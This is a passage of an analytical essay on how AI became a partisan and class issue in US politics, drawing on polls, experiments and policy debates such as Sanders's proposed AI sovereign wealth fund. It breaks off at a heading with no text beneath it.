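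Republicans in Congress have disagreed among themselves about regulation, and a voter would have had trouble finding out the party's position on state AI laws. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders tried twice to block states from regulating AI by attaching the measure to must-pass bills, and failed both times. Tech Brew reports that 99 senators voted against the measure on one of those occasions, so nearly every Republican senator rejected it. President Trump then signed an executive order telling officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework instead.

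Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the poll's margin of error. About one in eight Republicans preferred the Democrats. Among independents, 64% had an unfavorable opinion of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats, so dislike of AI can't simply reflect loyalty to the Democratic Party.

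Democrats and Republicans are much further apart on climate change than on AI. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, a gap of 55 points. The gap over whether AI is bad for society is less than a third of that, and even the gap over AI and inequality is little more than half. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but nearly half of Republicans think AI is bad for society, far more than the 23% who called climate change a major threat.

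The climate gap also grew differently. In the ten years before that survey, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat rose from about six in ten, while the Republican share barely changed. On AI, the parties have moved in opposite directions since 2023, which can open a gap faster.

### Who uses AI at work

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, even though they have a lower opinion of it. In *The Politics of AI*, the economists Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used it frequently in the first quarter of 2026. Democrats also used it for a broader range of tasks. Bloom and Makridis wanted to know whether these differences reflect political attitudes or the kinds of jobs that Democrats and Republicans have.

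Bloom and Makridis used the Gallup Workforce Panel, which repeatedly surveys a large, representative sample of American workers. They counted people as frequent users if they said they used AI in their role "daily" or "a few times a week". They assigned independents to the party they had most recently belonged to and left out anyone who had only ever been independent. This removed about a third of the responses, so the findings describe people with some history of supporting a party, not the whole workforce.

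The gap between Democrats and Republicans in frequent AI use has grown in percentage points but shrunk in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans were frequent users, a difference of 3.6 points. By early 2026 the difference was 5.1 points. But because frequent use had more than doubled in both parties, Democrats were only 20% more likely than Republicans to be frequent users, down from nearly 40% in 2024.

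Education accounts for most of the difference. In the panel, 57% of Democrats have a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, and graduates are about twice as likely as other workers to use generative AI. If 36% of graduates and 18% of non-graduates used AI frequently, regardless of party, about 28% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans would be frequent users. Education alone would then produce a gap of about five points, almost the same as the real one.

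Bloom and Makridis tested this with regression models, which estimate how much of the gap remains between people who are otherwise alike. Once they controlled for education, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. When they also compared people within the same occupations and industries, the gap reversed, and Republicans were slightly heavier users. They think the original gap reflects where people work and what skills they have, and has little to do with politics. They don't conclude from the reversal that Republicans are keener on AI.

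Comparing Democrats and Republicans within the same occupation can control for too much. If political outlook affects which careers people choose, some of its influence on AI use works through their jobs, and the comparison leaves that part out. For example, politics may help lead a progressive graduate into publishing and a conservative one into construction management, where they will have different opportunities to use a chatbot. But because this is an influence on careers and not on attitudes to AI, comparing people in similar jobs is the right way to find out whether a Democrat is more willing to use AI than a Republican colleague.

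The same sorting appears geographically. Brookings, a Washington research institute, used each county's mix of jobs to estimate how exposed its workers are to AI, and found the most exposure in urban areas with many office jobs. Large cities also tend to vote Democratic. The researchers warn that the political pattern is a byproduct of where people work, and quote Bloom and Makridis in support.

Democratic and Republican workers may have begun to differ in how much they fear losing their jobs to AI. Gallup asks workers how likely it is that technology or AI will eliminate their job within five years. Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans gave statistically indistinguishable answers. By the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 4.2 points had opened, and differences in education and occupation did not explain it. One quarter is limited evidence, but the gap is consistent with the other surveys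 from 2026, in which Democrats were more worried about jobs.

Sorting by education and occupation also does not explain the wider reversal in opinion well. Democrats were already more likely to have degrees and office jobs in 2021 and 2023, when they were the less worried party. The mix of jobs and qualifications within each party changes slowly, and it changed far too little between 2023 and 2026 to make Republicans calmer about AI and Democrats more afraid of it.

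## What turns a new technology into a partisan issue?

A new technology can become partisan in several ways. Party supporters may follow their leaders, or judge the technology by what they already believe about business and government. Politicians may take sides to win votes, and interest groups may link the technology to causes that already divide the parties. Polls alone can rarely separate these explanations, because any of them could produce a growing party gap. Experiments are more informative because, if researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, a later difference in opinion between the groups must come from the messages or from chance.

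### Following party leaders

President Trump has given Republicans a strong cue to support AI. His administration wants fewer rules and more infrastructure, and has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Members of Congress are sending clearer cues too. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes a database of members' bills and public statements, in which most Democrats call for tighter safeguards and most Republicans would leave the industry largely alone.

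In some cases, voters seem to have followed these cues. Republicans became less worried about AI between 2023 and 2025, and the reversal in confidence that Pew Research Center found also favored the party in power.

On policy, however, Republican voters have mostly not followed Trump. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation. In a survey the next month, majorities of both parties supported five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, although respondents saw some merit in the argument that rules would slow innovation (University of Maryland, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In another poll, by the AI Policy Institute, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats,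 Republicans feel about AI?*).

The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for stricter rules, found bipartisan opposition to overriding state AI laws in three surveys during 2025. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* adds that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them pay for harm. An advocacy group's choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the Maryland survey is consistent with these findings.

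One reason may be that Republicans hear conflicting cues. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and promoted an AI "bill of rights", which failed. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that the administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, who was the AI Action Plan's lead author, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. A Republican in Florida can therefore oppose the president's policy and still agree with the state's Republican governor.

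Democrats have no president to follow, and their leaders also disagree. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB-1047, a bill to regulate AI companies. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) places that veto at the center of the debate over how to share AI's benefits. City Journal notes that New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centers, while Maine's Democratic governor vetoed a similar measure. Some Democratic operatives complain that the party can't decide whose side it is on, according to *What the public really thinks about AI*.

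Democratic voters nevertheless became more worried, and it is hard to explain this as voters following their own leaders. They may have been reacting against Trump, or against the technology executives who joined him at his inauguration. People can turn against a position because a leader they dislike supports it, though nobody has shown that this happened with AI.

In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Saunders thinks the real divide runs through both parties, between populists and cosmopolitans. The populists include left-wing supporters of Bernie Sanders, and education is the best single predictor of which camp a person belongs to. If Saunders is right, a leader who takes a firm position on AI risks offending part of their own party, and conflicting cues are likely to continue.

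The evidence that party cues shape opinions of AI is only correlational. A direct test would show everyone the same AI policy and randomly vary which party's leaders supported it, but no such experiment appears to have been published. The closest is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), which found, in an experiment with 2,144 participants, that a chatbot was worse at changing people's minds about misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. This is causal evidence that partisan labels affect how people respond to an AI product, but it doesn't show that the labels change opinions of AI in general.

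### Fitting AI into older beliefs

People who have never heard a politician mention AI can still form an opinion of it by considering who will gain and who will lose. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about this for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, since published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The questions covered effects on firms, consumers and workers, including whether AI would lower prices and whether it would complement or replace workers' skills.

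The team sorted respondents with latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups in patterns of answers. Suppose half of all respondents agree that AI will replace workers, and half agree that it will harm consumers. If the two answers were unrelated, a quarter of respondents would agree with both statements. Now suppose respondents fall into two hidden groups of equal size, and members of one group agree with each statement 90% of the time and members of the other 10%. Half of all respondents still agree with each statement, but 41% agree with both, because 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

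Latent class analysis works backward from the observed combinations of answers to estimate how large the groups are and how their members tend to answer. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, stresses that the groups are based on people's beliefs, not on traits such as age or income. Any link with party is therefore a finding, not something the researchers built in. But researchers have to decide how many groups describe the answers best, so the method doesn't prove that there are exactly four kinds of people.

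The team found four groups:

- Complementers think AI will improve workers' skills, create jobs, raise wages and lower prices. They tend to support policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining, education and wage insurance, which makes up part of a worker's lost pay after a move to a worse-paid job.
- Substituters think AI will replace workers and make the economy worse. They are more likely to support taxes on automation, strict regulation of AI and limits on immigration.
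- Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects its promoters promise.
- Uncertains don't know what to expect.

The last two groups, the Skeptics and the Uncertains, are harder to tell apart. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes Skeptics as highly doubtful, whereas the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as lacking decisive views. Neither account links either group to distinctive policies.

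Complementers leaned liberal and Substituters leaned conservative, according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*. But the Substituters' policies were a mix. Limiting immigration is a Republican priority, while taxing and regulating companies is usually closer to the Democrats' program. Either party can offer something to a person afraid of AI, so general beliefs about business and government don't determine which party that person will prefer.

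The groups' beliefs predict their policy preferences, but this correlation doesn't show which causes which. Someone might want less immigration because AI seems to threaten jobs, or might already want less immigration and see any economic change as another reason for it. An experiment by the political scientist Nicole Wu gives some causal evidence. When Americans learned that robots threatened jobs, Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turned against trade, so the same news pushed people toward complaints their party already made. But Wu's experiment was about robots, and people may respond differently to generative AI.

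Party may have little effect on people's views of AI once their other views are taken into account. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a survey in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. After accounting for characteristics including education, income and ideology, the researchers found that party had no significant effect. We would expect this result if people judge AI according to their wider beliefs. However, people may have adopted some of those beliefs from their party, so party could still have an indirect influence.

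### Lower prices against lost jobs

The same team also tested whether people treat AI like offshoring, which moves jobs abroad and helped turn many voters against free trade. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to measure how much each one matters. According to the team's *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Coming AI Backlash*, about 6,000 Americans and Canadians each read four of 81 scenarios, all about either AI or offshoring. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25% more jobs in data science. In another, prices stayed the same while a quarter of customer service jobs disappeared.

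Price changes affected people's support at least as much as changes in employment in every type of scenario. This evidence is causal because respondents were randomly assigned the prices and job losses they saw. It suggests that AI could become more popular if it visibly made things cheaper, even if some people lost their jobs to it. But the scenarios involved other people's jobs, and respondents might care less about cheap smartphones if they were losing their own.

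Magistro and colleagues found that respondents preferred AI to offshoring, and that Democrats did so most strongly. Support among Republicans and Canadians varied more with the details. The researchers described this as an emerging partisan divide in the United States, with Democrats more favorable to AI.

The team also asked which policies people wanted in response, on a scale from one (strong opposition) to five (strong support). Retraining scored highest, averaging about four, followed by regulation and then social spending. According to the article, respondents ranked retraining first regardless of party, but its figures for Republicans contradict this. Republicans gave immigration limits 4.0, while they gave trade restrictions 3.5, about the same as retraining. Retraining does have cross-party support in that Republicans favored it on average, but it was not their first choice.

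"Retraining" may also be popular partly because it is vague. Magistro points out that it can mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI is less likely to affect. A Democrat and a Republican could both support it but disagree about who should pay for it and what the courses should teach.

Both studies rely on a survey from November 2023, when Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. The groups fit that pattern, with conservatives more likely to expect AI to replace workers. By 2026, Democrats were more likely to expect job losses. Borwein and Magistro's team was right that beliefs about AI could divide voters by party, but those beliefs did not determine which party would become more hostile. People who fear losing work to a machine may demand less immigration or higher taxes on the rich.

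It isn't clear whether individuals changed their minds or whether the same beliefs now lead people toward different parties. The Russell Sage Foundation is funding four more surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, which should show how the four groups change. Another experiment, planned in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), could show whether the way people see themselves affects their response to AI. Its 600 to 800 participants would reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, and then divide $100 among four organizations. The study's registration gives no results yet.

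### Looking for votes

Protecting workers from technology has been a weak campaign promise, although politicians have an obvious reason to take up an issue that worries most of the public. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, tested this promise in ten countries. Each respondent read an excerpt from a candidate's speech that promised to protect workers from one of three threats: offshoring, automation and AI, or changes in what consumers buy. Some speeches added populist language, some added both populist and ethno-nationalist language (which appeals to a nation defined by ancestry or culture), and some added neither.

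Respondents supported protecting workers from technology less than protecting them from the other two threats. But all the styles appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, so a candidate didn't need nationalist language to win them over. If AI makes many more people feel vulnerable, promising protection could help candidates more.

Automation may be a weak political issue because it has no obvious villain. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue that offshoring is politically powerful because voters can see an outside group gaining from it, whereas automation benefits no such group. McGill University describes an experiment in which offshoring, but not automation, increased demand for leaders with authoritarian traits, such as a willingness to use force. This argument may apply less well to generative AI than to factory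 robots, because the companies that sell generative AI have famous and very rich owners, and politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon now attack them.

The largest experiment on political messages about AI suggests that politicians have had good reason to hesitate. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy just before the 2024 US election. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three online petitions, each matching one of the statements.

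In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. This is good causal evidence that messages can change what people want from the government.

The statements did not persuade more people to act. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced that share by about 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a politician would say to exploit the backlash, increased demand for action and had no significant effect on willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which goes further than these results support.

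They also report that the statements reduced polarization, because a larger share of those willing to sign a petition chose the balanced one. The statements generally had the most effect on people whose existing beliefs they contradicted. But people who choose a moderate petition may still disagree along party lines, and the fictitious politician had no party. If the pessimistic statement had been attributed to Trump or Newsom, Democrats and Republicans might have reacted in opposite ways. The effects were also temporary. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views. A real campaign can repeat its message, so its effects may last longer.

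Politicians could also misjudge which message voters want to hear. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, and finds systematic differences between the two groups' beliefs about how AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. A politician who sees AI mainly as good for business might miss an opportunity that is obvious to voters.

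In May 2026, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, in the newsletter freesystems, reported no sign of a radical political program against AI and cited a Fox News poll in which at most 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue. The next month, New York's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers. Politicians can thus act before an issue becomes a national priority, perhaps because a data center matters a great deal to the people who live beside it.

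### Attaching AI to older causes

Interest groups can make AI partisan by linking it to disputes that already divide the parties, or keep it bipartisan by avoiding them. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four triggers that can set the parties against each other:

- how people define the problem, for example as secrecy or as racial discrimination
- which policy tool they propose, from a simple notice to a ban
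- who takes part in the debate, such as academics, companies or civil rights groups
- which existing area of policy the issue becomes part of, such as policing or education

Each policy area has its own experts, lobbyists and familiar arguments. AI touches many of these areas, so its supporters and critics can look for the one where they are most likely to succeed. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

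A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. The response rate was only about 2%, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. Members of both parties agreed on general principles. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

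The legislators began to disagree when asked about details. Formal government regulation was preferred by 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, and Republicans ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. On self-driving vehicles, 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought so. Both questions were about AI, but only policing already divided the parties.

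An Idaho law from 2019 shows how redefining a problem can bring the parties together. It dealt with software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters told a House committee that such software could discriminate by race, and the original bill required proof that it was free of bias. One legislator denied any such bias, and a representative of criminal defense lawyers argued that the existing bail system was the bigger injustice.

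The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then switched to arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, its supporters dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased. The final version instead let the public inspect the records behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

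The American Bail Coalition, a trade association for companies that insure bail, helped write the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the software would have made such releases easier. Republicans often listen to business, but here an established business wanted more regulation of a new one. Jacobson and colleagues expect such alliances to become less common as AI developers get better at lobbying.

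In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance companies' use of AI became a fight about racial discrimination. Insurers testified against it, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some Republicans supported a bill limiting facial recognition in schools as well as by the police, even though it was stricter than the insurance bill. Six academics had spoken or submitted testimony in favor of the facial recognition bill.

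These cases make it plausible that the four triggers cause polarization, but they don't prove it. The two Colorado bills differed in their subject, their witnesses and the kind of organization they regulated, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law. Most of the software in question made predictions about people rather than generating text or images, and the debates came before ChatGPT.

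### Genetically modified food and COVID-19 vaccines

A technology can face strong opposition for years without dividing the parties. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought genetically modified food was worse for health than other food. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studied why some scientific questions split Americans politically, used genetically modified food as an example of one that doesn't. Party leaders gave their supporters no simple cue about what to think of it. When Congress overrode state labeling laws in 2016, a Republican and a Democratic senator negotiated the compromise.

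COVID-19 vaccines divided the parties within months. By August 2021, 86% of Democrats but only 60% of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to Pew, even though the Trump administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development. The pandemic was already a partisan issue because the parties had spent most of 2020 arguing about lockdowns and masks. Vaccine mandates then added a familiar dispute about government power.

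In an experiment on party cues, Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans a vaccine endorsement from either Republican or Democratic leaders. Those who saw the Republican endorsement were more willing to get vaccinated. Cues from a person's own party can therefore affect even a private medical decision, although outside the experiment Republican leaders were sending mixed messages at the time.

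Like genetically modified food, AI worries many people in both parties, and its critics include politicians who agree on little else. Like the Covid-19 vaccines, it has a connection with Trump and raises an old argument about how much the government should regulate. But Republicans who distrusted the vaccines could refuse a dose, whereas AI can affect people's jobs and electricity prices even if they never use a chatbot. Those effects may keep some Republicans critical of AI whatever their leaders tell them.

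## Is the conflict over AI a class conflict?

Seen as a class conflict, the dispute over AI is between people who own the technology and people who work for a living. This framing describes many people's reasons for disliking AI fairly well, but class is a poor predictor of who dislikes it. Rich and poor Americans are about equally likely to see a high risk that AI will increase inequality, and many of the workers whose tasks chatbots do best are graduates in office jobs.

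The class argument usually runs as follows:

1. AI lets owners replace work that they now pay people to do.
2. Most of the gains go to a few companies and their investors.
3. Workers and the public had no say in this.
4. The public should therefore resist AI, tax it or own part of it.

The first three steps of the argument are claims that evidence can support or undermine. The last is a choice between remedies that can conflict, since slowing AI down would also shrink the profits available to tax. People who make the argument want different things largely because they stress different steps.

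### Who makes the argument

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of the industry. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a June 2026 bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock to a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. Any new AI company that grew large enough would also owe the tax, according to Newsday. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the commission would cast the public's shareholder votes. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders explains that the public's representatives could say "sorry, you can't do that" if the companies' billionaire owners wanted to do something harmful.

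Sanders also argues that the public has already earned its share, because developers built AI from humanity's shared knowledge and the work of tens of millions of people. This argument doesn't depend on AI eliminating jobs. Taken on its own, it is too broad, since almost every technology company relies on publicly funded science and other people's ideas. But AI developers copied particular works by particular people, so their debt is easier to identify.

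Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying out 5% a year. That is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American, which would help but would not replace a lost salary. The source of the cash is also unclear. Large technology companies usually pay dividends of less than 1% of their share price, so the fund would have to either make them pay out far more or sell some of its shares. Selling shares would gradually reduce the public's votes and the control that Sanders wants. The office adds that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public's fund would still lose value if the shares fell.

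The Washington Examiner opinion article *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* objects that, unlike most stable sovereign wealth funds, this plan would have the government own the companies directly. Norway's fund does own shares, but it spreads them over thousands of companies and avoids controlling any of them. A government that owned half of the AI industry would also profit whenever AI companies sold software that replaced workers, which might make it less eager to regulate them.

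President Trump has nonetheless expressed interest in a similar idea. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said in June that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The administration had already taken stakes in other companies connected to national security, according to Semafor's *Debatable*, which also found plenty of skepticism in Congress. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that the debate is moving from how to regulate AI to who should own it. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, opposes Sanders's bill but acknowledges that it appeals even to conservatives.

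Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, agrees with Sanders that AI threatens jobs and that the public has too little control, but his main demand is safety testing. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies urged the president to require government approval before companies release their most powerful models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In their letter, they attack "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public, compare AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and list dangers including bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. Government approval might prevent a disaster, but it would not help a copywriter who lost work to a safe chatbot.

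Sanders and Bannon could therefore campaign together without agreeing about taxes or public ownership. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes plans for both to speak at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that organized it, has published 33 principles for its campaign, including that humans must remain in charge of AI.

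The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, is more concerned about power than income. Its report *Artificial Power* argues that people with power mostly use AI on everyone else, for example in hiring, banking and criminal justice, where those affected often cannot opt out or correct mistakes. The institute considers the usefulness of ChatGPT less important than whether OpenAI's power is good for society. It also thinks the industry is a financial bubble. If so, Sanders's fund could be a bad bargain, because the public would own a half stake in companies about to lose much of their value.

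Unions have mostly tried to limit AI through contracts. After the 2023 strikes, Hollywood screenwriters won a rule barring studios from requiring them to use AI, and actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. These agreements let the studios keep using AI and don't depend on Congress. However, only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most people who fear for their jobs have nobody to negotiate such a contract.

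### AI populism

In *AI populism's warning shots*, the writer Jasmine Sun (2026) defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". In Sun's account, AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on the public to lay people off and watch them more closely. They care little whether a chatbot is useful or a self-driving taxi is safer, because they object to what AI is doing to society. This would help explain why AI has not become more popular as its use has grown. But Sun does not estimate how many people hold the whole worldview, and someone can worry about layoffs without thinking that anyone planned them.

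Sun adds that AI gives people a convenient argument for policies they already wanted. Sanders can use it to argue for public health insurance or a tax on billionaires, and the Pentagon can use it to argue for more control over private companies. Nobody knows how fast AI will develop, so it is hard to show that any of these policies is unnecessary.

The journalist Brian Merchant doubts that AI populism is new. In a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he argues that most people see AI as an extension of an already unfair economy, so the right word is simply "populism". If he is right, many people would accept the same technology if they received a fair share of the gains. That may not be enough if people have come to see AI itself as the enemy.

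The essay that quotes Merchant takes the first view, blaming elites in English-speaking countries for keeping the benefits of economic change since about 1980 and leaving others with the costs. It argues that many people in China are optimistic about AI, despite high youth unemployment, because their living standards have risen for decades and they trust their leaders to share the gains. It also quotes the columnist Michelle Goldberg, who thinks Americans dislike AI partly because they know their government is too weak to distribute the technology's benefits. These explanations are plausible, but they don't fit Europe very well. Many European countries have stronger unions and more generous welfare systems than the United States, yet Ipsos found that Europeans, like North Americans, are more nervous about AI than people in Asia.

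### The "permanent underclass" and executives' forecasts

Some people who build AI also expect ownership to matter more than work. People in Silicon Valley have a running joke about a coming "permanent underclass". If AI could do every job, people could no longer earn a living from their labor or use it to bargain for better pay. Those who owned shares in AI companies would have money and influence, while everyone else would be unable to improve their position by working harder.

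Sun told 80,000 Hours that most people don't believe this literally, but that it has influenced what some of them do. Young workers told Sun they had sought jobs at AI companies specifically to avoid the underclass. A friend who is a doctoral student at Berkeley said about half of their cohort had decided to finish early and join those companies. Sun also asked researchers at leading AI companies what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Most had none, and whatever their politics, they expected AI to displace many workers within a few years.

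These were private conversations with people Sun happened to meet, so they can't show how common such beliefs are. Very high salaries would attract young researchers even if they had no theory about the end of work. The researchers also gave reasons for continuing that had little to do with money. Many believed that AI would cure diseases and make goods much cheaper, and some thought that if they didn't build it, a competitor would.

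Executives have made similar predictions in public, and their critics repeat them. After Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 about entry-level white-collar jobs, Bannon told podcast listeners that without action there would be "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30", according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). Sanders made a popular video that consists largely of executives talking about AI. Sun thinks messages meant for investors and recruits sound much worse to the public. Sacks blames AI chief executives for the appeal of Sanders's plan.

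The executives' forecasts are weak evidence. Executives know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but they don't know how quickly a hospital or law firm will reorganize its work. They also benefit when investors think their products are powerful. Critics who consider the executives dishonest have even less reason to trust their forecasts. But the forecasts do support the complaint that the public had no say, because they show that companies pressed ahead with a technology their own leaders expected to put many people out of work.

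Some companies have begun to accept parts of the class argument. Sun describes a 2026 policy paper in which OpenAI raised the possibility of higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week, and criticized the concentration of wealth in companies like itself. Sun believes the conflict can end peacefully only if the public receives a meaningful share of the gains, but does not yet know what such a deal would contain.

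### Does AI replace paid work?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey distinguishes between technologies that enable workers and technologies that replace them. In a passage Sun quotes from Frey's *The Technology Trap*, the telescope is an enabling technology, because it let astronomers do something new and put few people out of work. The power loom was a replacing technology, because it took over the work of hand-loom weavers. Frey argues that people judge a technology by its effect on their income, so they are more likely to resist one that replaces them.

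The same generative AI chatbot may help a shopkeeper who can't afford a lawyer understand a contract, and replace a junior employee who summarized contracts at a law firm. Even within one occupation, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI lets each translator do twice as much work, and the price of translation falls by half. If customers order 50% more, the industry needs 75 translators for every 100 it had before. If they order three times as much, it needs 150.

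The job losses so far have been small compared with the forecasts. US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the job cuts they attributed to AI in 2026 equal about two days of typical layoffs. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, far below the 20% Amodei had warned of.

That warning covered the period up to 2030, so it could still come true. Layoff figures also leave out people whom companies never hired. If an accounting firm stops recruiting graduates because software can do their work, it hasn't laid anyone off, but graduates have one less place to start their careers. This matters especially for Amodei's forecast, which was about entry-level work.

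Industrialization eventually made British workers far richer, Frey writes, but their wages first stagnated for decades while profits grew. A weaver who opposed the power loom could have been right that it would hurt him for the rest of his working life, even though workers gained over the next century. Economists who point out that new technology has always created new jobs are usually talking about the longer period.

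### Who gains, and who decides?

AI benefits more people than just investors. Anyone with an internet connection can use a free chatbot, and the help may be worth most to people with little money or education. A tenant can ask for an explanation of a lease, and someone writing in a second language can check a job application, while richer people could already pay a lawyer or an editor. Cheaper goods could also make AI more popular, since Magistro and colleagues found that prices affected people's support at least as much as jobs did.

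When the AI Now Institute wrote its report, AI companies were losing money on every user they gained. The report put OpenAI's losses at $5 billion and its value at $300 billion. In effect, investors were paying for the public to use ChatGPT cheaply, hoping for much larger profits later. AI Now takes the losses as a sign of an unsound business, but they also show that users were getting more than they paid for. This may not last. The institute describes cloud companies automatically adding AI features to software their business customers already use, then raising the price.

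If the large profits do arrive, most of them will probably go to people who are already rich. Many Americans own some technology shares through their pensions, but the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of all household wealth in stocks, according to Federal Reserve data. The claim that a few people will receive most of the financial gains is therefore stronger than the claim that the public will get nothing. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Defends AI Nationalization Plan* (2026) reports that Sanders goes further, calling the economic landscape "much worse" than that of the Gilded Age, a period of extreme inequality in the late 19th century.

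People may also expect to lose from AI because of their experience with earlier technology. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told The Atlantic (*The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, 2026) that many Americans doubt, based on the past 20 years, that they will be among the winners. Social media was also free and popular, and many of its users now regret what it did to their attention or their children, so a cheap chatbot may not reassure them.

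The claim that the public had no say is partly true. Nobody voted on whether OpenAI should release ChatGPT, but the same is true of most products, and about half of American adults have chosen to use a chatbot. AI Now replies that nobody is asked to consent to the uses with the most serious consequences. Job applicants who choose not to use ChatGPT still can't easily avoid an employer's screening software.

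The essay that blames elites for the backlash cites a well-known 2014 study in which rich Americans had substantial influence over policy, while average citizens had little or none. Later researchers objected that rich and middle-income Americans agree about most policies, so both usually get what they want. The record on AI is mixed. The Senate sided with most voters when it rejected a measure to stop states from regulating AI, but President Trump then pursued much the same goal as that measure by executive order.

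Sun's friends in the industry complain that blocking a data center only moves it to another country. Sun thinks they are probably right but are missing the point, because most people don't know anyone at an AI company and blocking a data center is one of the few ways they can influence what it does. AI populists also don't represent everyone they claim to speak for. For example, a campaign against self-driving taxis may protect drivers' incomes but harm passengers who cannot drive.

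### Is the backlash snobbery?

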